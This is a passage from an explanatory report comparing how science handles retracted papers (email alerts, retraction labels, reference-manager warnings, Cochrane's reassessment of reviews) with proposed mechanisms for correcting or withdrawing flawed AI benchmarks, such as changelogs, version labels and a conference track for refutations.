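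Two of the 88 publications already had corrections when the researchers began emailing in autumn 2020. They contacted authors of each of the other 86 up to three times, randomizing whether the email went to one author or up to three, and whether it also went to the journal's editor. Emailing several authors raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, while including the editor made no clear difference. The researchers got replies about 44 of the 86 publications.

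A year later, only nine of the 86 publications had been corrected. Neither the extra recipients nor the size of the problem made a correction more likely. Because the researchers emailed somebody about every publication, the trial can't show how many of the nine would have been corrected anyway.

Lack of awareness can't explain most of these failures, since somebody replied in half the cases. Correcting a review requires its authors to redo an analysis that may be more than ten years old, and they get little credit for it. Avenell and colleagues conclude that email alerts are inadequate and that affected publications should carry a mark until their authors resolve the concerns.

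### Marking the original

The best evidence for marking retracted references comes from Wikipedia, where editors corrected them faster if RetractionBot had flagged them, though the comparison was not randomized. A flag there could plausibly prompt more corrections than an email does in medicine, because anyone who sees it can fix the page in a minute, whereas only the authors or the journal can correct a published review.

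NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) explains how journal publishers should mark a retracted paper. The publisher adds "RETRACTED:" to the title, with the colon to distinguish the label from a title that happens to begin with the word "retracted". It also watermarks the PDF and puts the retraction date on the first page. The publisher makes the retraction notice free to read, links the notice and the paper to each other, and sends the new status to the databases and archives that received the original.

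NISO also wants publishers to inform, where feasible, the people responsible for work that relies heavily on the paper, such as a meta-analysis. Those people then decide what to do, and this step failed in most of Avenell and colleagues' cases. The standard is voluntary and doesn't cover ordinary corrections, which a benchmark with some faulty tasks usually needs instead of a retraction.

Nobody seems to have measured the standard's effect on citations. *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* (Schneider, Woods and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of urology papers in which retracted papers without a watermark had more citations than those with one. This is weak evidence that watermarks reduce citations, because journals that watermark their PDFs may also publicize retractions better in other ways.

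Retraction marks often fail to reach other copies of a paper. Schneider and colleagues describe a study of the first 46 retracted Covid-19 papers, which found that more than half were still on various websites in their original form, without a retraction notice, up to eight months later. Databases have missed retractions too. A 2020 search found 8,654 papers in Scopus that had a retraction label in the title but not in the field that software uses to identify retractions. Scopus has since fixed most of them.

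Gracia's search of OpenAlex showed that even a correct label in a database doesn't prevent citations. Gracia tried to check how 32 citations made after retraction used the retracted papers, but could confirm only 24, partly because publishers' websites blocked access. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. The check fell short of Gracia's own standard for a measurement, so these are only examples.

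### Checking at the moment of reuse

Reference managers, programs that store papers and format citations, can warn people about retracted papers while they write. Zotero introduced retraction alerts in June 2019, Papers in September 2021 and EndNote in November 2021. According to *Resource Review*, an evaluation of EndNote 21, the program checks a new record within minutes and scans the library again whenever the user opens it. It also displays a warning when the user adds a retracted paper to a Word document. This requires a free online account.

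Er-Reguyeg, in *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, found that Zotero or EndNote would have identified every retracted paper in the study, including any that the source website had failed to label as retracted. This is good evidence that the software can detect retractions, but it doesn't show that people then leave the papers out, which no study seems to have measured.

DeVito and colleagues suggest that retraction alerts such as Zotero's may already be reducing citations of retracted papers, which would have limited how much further their emails could reduce them. But more than four years after Zotero introduced its alerts, four out of five respondents to their survey didn't know about the retractions, which suggests the alerts had not reached many people.

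An alert in a reference manager still has a big advantage over an email to past users, because it can reach someone who is about to cite the paper for the first time. Journals could run the same check on every manuscript, but Er-Reguyeg reports that only a few ask authors to confirm that they excluded retracted articles. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* recommends that reference managers also print a paper's retracted status in the bibliography and pass it to the programs reviewers use to select studies. A reader would then see the warning even if the author ignored it.

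RetractionBot, Cochrane and the three reference managers all use the Retraction Watch database, which is openly available through Crossref, so thousands of journals don't have to notify each one separately. AI evaluations have no equivalent list, so a developer building a similar alert would first have to collect the withdrawals.

### Redoing the dependent work

Cochrane combines labels on retracted studies, direct notice and recalculation. In 2025 it began labeling retracted studies in CENTRAL, its database of clinical trials. It then searched its reviews for retracted studies that had contributed to the results, ignoring those that the reviewers had excluded or mentioned only as background. According to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* (2026), about 90 of Cochrane's more than 9,500 reviews, just under 1%, had used a retracted paper in their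 analyses.

This may be an undercount. Retraction Watch also reports that 17% of the reviews in an earlier study, apparently Xu and colleagues', came from Cochrane, which would be about 144 of 847. The two counts may cover different versions of the same reviews, since Cochrane updates many of them.

When a Cochrane review includes a retracted study, Cochrane contacts the review's authors and posts a note on the review saying that an assessment is under way. The authors work out how much the study contributed, and editors then decide whether to retract the review or update the note to say that the conclusions still hold. Readers get a warning even if the authors take a long time or never reply. Cochrane can do this because it publishes the reviews, just as Springer Nature could search its own papers for the autism photos.

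One of the two reviews that served as tests, on antioxidants for reduced fertility, included seven studies that journals later retracted and two that had expressions of concern. The review's next update will leave all nine out of its analyses. The other review, on drugs for infertility in women with a hormonal disorder, included four retracted studies, but removing them would not change its overall findings. Retraction Watch quotes Jodi Schneider as saying that a notice is important even when the impact is minimal, because it shows readers that somebody has checked.

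The antioxidant review also shows how slow the old approach was. A tool called the Feet of Clay Detector flagged four of the review's studies in December 2023, and Cochrane took a year to post a note.

Cochrane's editors have no fixed rule for when to retract a review. While they were developing the process, some people thought 15% of the data coming from a retracted study was enough to retract a review, others wanted more than 50%, and others thought this should rarely be a reason. One editor could therefore retract a review with 30% of its data from a retracted trial, while another could keep it. Cochrane is researching whether it can set clearer thresholds.

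Cochrane ignores the stated reason for a retraction in its assessments because publishers may leave some reasons out of a notice, for example after legal arguments. *Developing Methods for Identifying Retracted Studies affecting Systematic Reviews*, a Cochrane conference abstract, notes that retractions range from duplicate publications to serious data errors, and that there are problems with how people categorize the reasons.

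By June 2026, this process had found many more affected reviews than it had resolved. Nobody yet knows how many conclusions will change, or whether the guideline panels that used the reviews will reconsider their advice. Cochrane does not control the panels, and nothing in the process requires them to act. The settlement over Evolv's weapons scanners went further by giving schools a right to cancel their contracts along with the notice.

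### Supplying a replacement

In the warehouse-fire experiments, giving people a replacement explanation reduced their reliance on the withdrawn information much more than a correction alone did. Outside the laboratory, people may keep using the original after a corrected version is released, as happened with the German Credit and CoNLL-03 datasets.

An organization that runs the tests itself can re-score models on a new version without waiting for each developer to switch. Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath, which let people compare models on version 2 sooner. A replacement can also arrive too late to be much use. SWE-Bench Pro V2 did for the leading models, which pass nearly all of it.

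Under Cochrane's rules on updates, authors can't simply delete a retracted study and republish the review, because the new date would imply that they had also searched for recent evidence. A new version of a benchmark can also give a false impression of how much was checked. When Epoch repaired two FrontierMath problems in January 2026, readers could have assumed that the rest were sound, until Epoch's warning in May. A version note should therefore list the tasks that were checked as well as those that changed.

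### Changelogs, labels and deprecation reports for AI

Some organizations that track AI models already use three of these remedies:

- **Changelogs.** Artificial Analysis publishes dated notes on the tests it adds to and removes from its coding index. A reader who wonders why a model's rating jumped can find out whether the test changed.
- **Separate pages for each version.** Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath, which preserves the old scores for people who have cited them and keeps them apart from the new ones.
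- **Warning labels.** Epoch's page on SWE-bench Verified has the word "Flawed" at the top, although the old error estimate further down shows that such pages need upkeep.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these mechanisms changes what users do. The known failures mostly happen when people copy a score elsewhere. LLM Reference still appears to mix the two versions of FrontierMath in one ranking, and a label on Epoch's site can't prevent that. Writing the version into the name of the score, as in "82% on FrontierMath v2", would help more, because people usually copy the name along with the number. Language models also did much better at choosing the current text of a law when a label came with the text.

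A ranking site could fairly easily test a label by showing it to a random half of its visitors and comparing how often the two groups download the scores or click through to the repaired version. This would measure only the first step toward reliance, but no one currently knows how labels affect even that step.

Fuller procedures, such as Luccioni and colleagues' standard report for dataset takedowns and San Joaquin and colleagues' plan for retiring benchmarks, are still proposals. The continued use of Tiny Images suggests that even a clear explanation isn't enough on its own to stop people using a withdrawn dataset.

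### A conference track for refutations

Other researchers often find the faults in a benchmark or method, but they may have nowhere prominent to publish them. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main machine-learning conferences. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, substantive, constructive and significant. The criticized paper's authors could take part in the review, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper, much as a journal links an erratum. This was only a proposal in June 2025.

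At the time, critics mostly relied on social media, blogs and smaller publications. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher found that a new training method had looked better than a standard one only because its inventors had set up the standard one badly. He reported this on Twitter and never published it, because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it. In another, a critique in the online journal *Distill* got 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized. People cite papers for many reasons, so citations are an imperfect measure of how many readers saw the critique, but the gap suggests how little visibility a critique can get.

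NeurIPS, one of these conferences, has already created a special track for datasets and benchmarks because researchers had too little incentive to submit such work to the main track.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider the objection that a separate track for critiques is unnecessary because good ones can already get into the main conferences. Some do, including a well-known critique that questioned years of claimed progress in reinforcement learning. But it covered papers up to six years old, so the field had already spent a lot of time building on them. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that a track could attract petty or hostile submissions, and that refutations can be wrong. One team claimed in a refutation that a defense against manipulated images didn't work, but later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims.

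The track would probably be too slow for benchmarks that developers use for only a few months. It would follow the normal conference timetable and need qualified reviewers, who Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say are in short supply. It also wouldn't let conferences retract anything. It would be more useful for methods and formulas that researchers build on for years, such as the OpenAI formula that turned out to be only a loose upper bound.

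### Three withdrawals within a day

The fastest correction among these cases was to OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew the three with a sign error so quickly that hardly anyone could have built on them.

An earlier retraction prevents more citations, even if the notice has the same effect on each later reader. In the invented citation history from earlier, a retraction that prevents 60% of later citations prevents 48 citations if it comes after one year and 18 if it comes after three.

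Several things probably helped OpenAI act quickly. The release was famous, and readers could check the proofs without requesting anything like patient records or company logs. A sign error also leaves little to argue about, whereas people can disagree over how much retracted data is acceptable in a Cochrane review. OpenAI had written and posted the manuscripts itself, so it didn't need an editor's decision. It also lost little by withdrawing three manuscripts, because it still had 719 others.

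A benchmark's maintainer can copy some of these conditions. If the maintainer publishes the tasks, the answer key and the models' attempts, outsiders can find faults themselves. But published tasks can end up in training data. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private for this reason, so few outsiders can check them. A maintainer could at least publish each faulty task after removing it from the test, when secrecy no longer matters, so others can judge whether the fault was real.

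When the facts take longer to establish, an interim warning can alert readers before the review ends. The National Academies want editors to assess a concern within four weeks. By week 12, the journal should have published a final or interim notice, or at least be deciding the outcome. MIT gave no such warning during its review of the materials study.

### Retiring embarrassing tests

If tests were easy to withdraw, developers could get rid of the ones their models do badly on. This worry is reasonable, given the timing of OpenAI's criticism of SWE-Bench Pro.

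Developers can already abandon a test without explaining why. Making formal withdrawals harder wouldn't stop this, and it would remove the published reasons outsiders need to judge the decision. Others could check OpenAI's criticism of Pro because the company published its reasons.

A developer can be right about every fault it reports and still mislead people by choosing which tests to audit, so checking each withdrawal isn't enough. Suppose ten popular tests all have serious faults, and a developer's model leads on five of them. If the developer audits only the other five, it can justify withdrawing its support from those five, and its model then leads on all the tests that remain.

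The remedy is to decide which tests to audit before seeing the scores. A developer could commit to auditing every test it reports, or an outside group could pick tests at random. Either could publish the audit results even when a test turns out to be sound. The old scores should also stay online, with a label, so that withdrawing a test doesn't hide a poor result. Where possible, someone other than the developer should re-score all the leading models on the repaired version, so readers can see whether the developer's model still trails, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the repaired Pro.

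| Mechanism | Best evidence | Measured effect | What it needs for AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email people who cited the original | Randomized trial with 15,921 retracted papers (DeVito and colleagues) | No significant change in citations after a year | A list of users, and another way to reach new ones |
| Ask authors to correct dependent work | Trial with 86 reviews and guidelines, all emailed (Avenell and colleagues) | Nine corrected after a year; emailing more authors brought replies but no more corrections | Somebody with the duty and time to redo the work |
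| Mark the original or references to it | Observational comparison on Wikipedia (Shi and colleagues) | Editors corrected flagged references at 2.3 times the rate of unflagged ones | A version and status that stay with the score when people copy it |
| Check at the moment of reuse | Detection check in ophthalmology (Er-Reguyeg) | Software would have found every retracted paper; effect on citations unknown | Permanent identifiers and a shared list of withdrawals |
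| Have the publisher reassess dependent work | Two test reviews at Cochrane | About 90 affected reviews found; one of the two tested keeps its overall findings | Records of which system cards and reports used each score |
| Supply a corrected replacement | Laboratory experiments (Johnson and Seifert) | Closed about three quarters of the gap that a correction alone had left | Prompt re-scoring of old and new models on the repaired test |
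| Publish refutations at conferences | None; proposed in 2025 (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Unknown | Conferences willing to host them, and faster review for short-lived tests |
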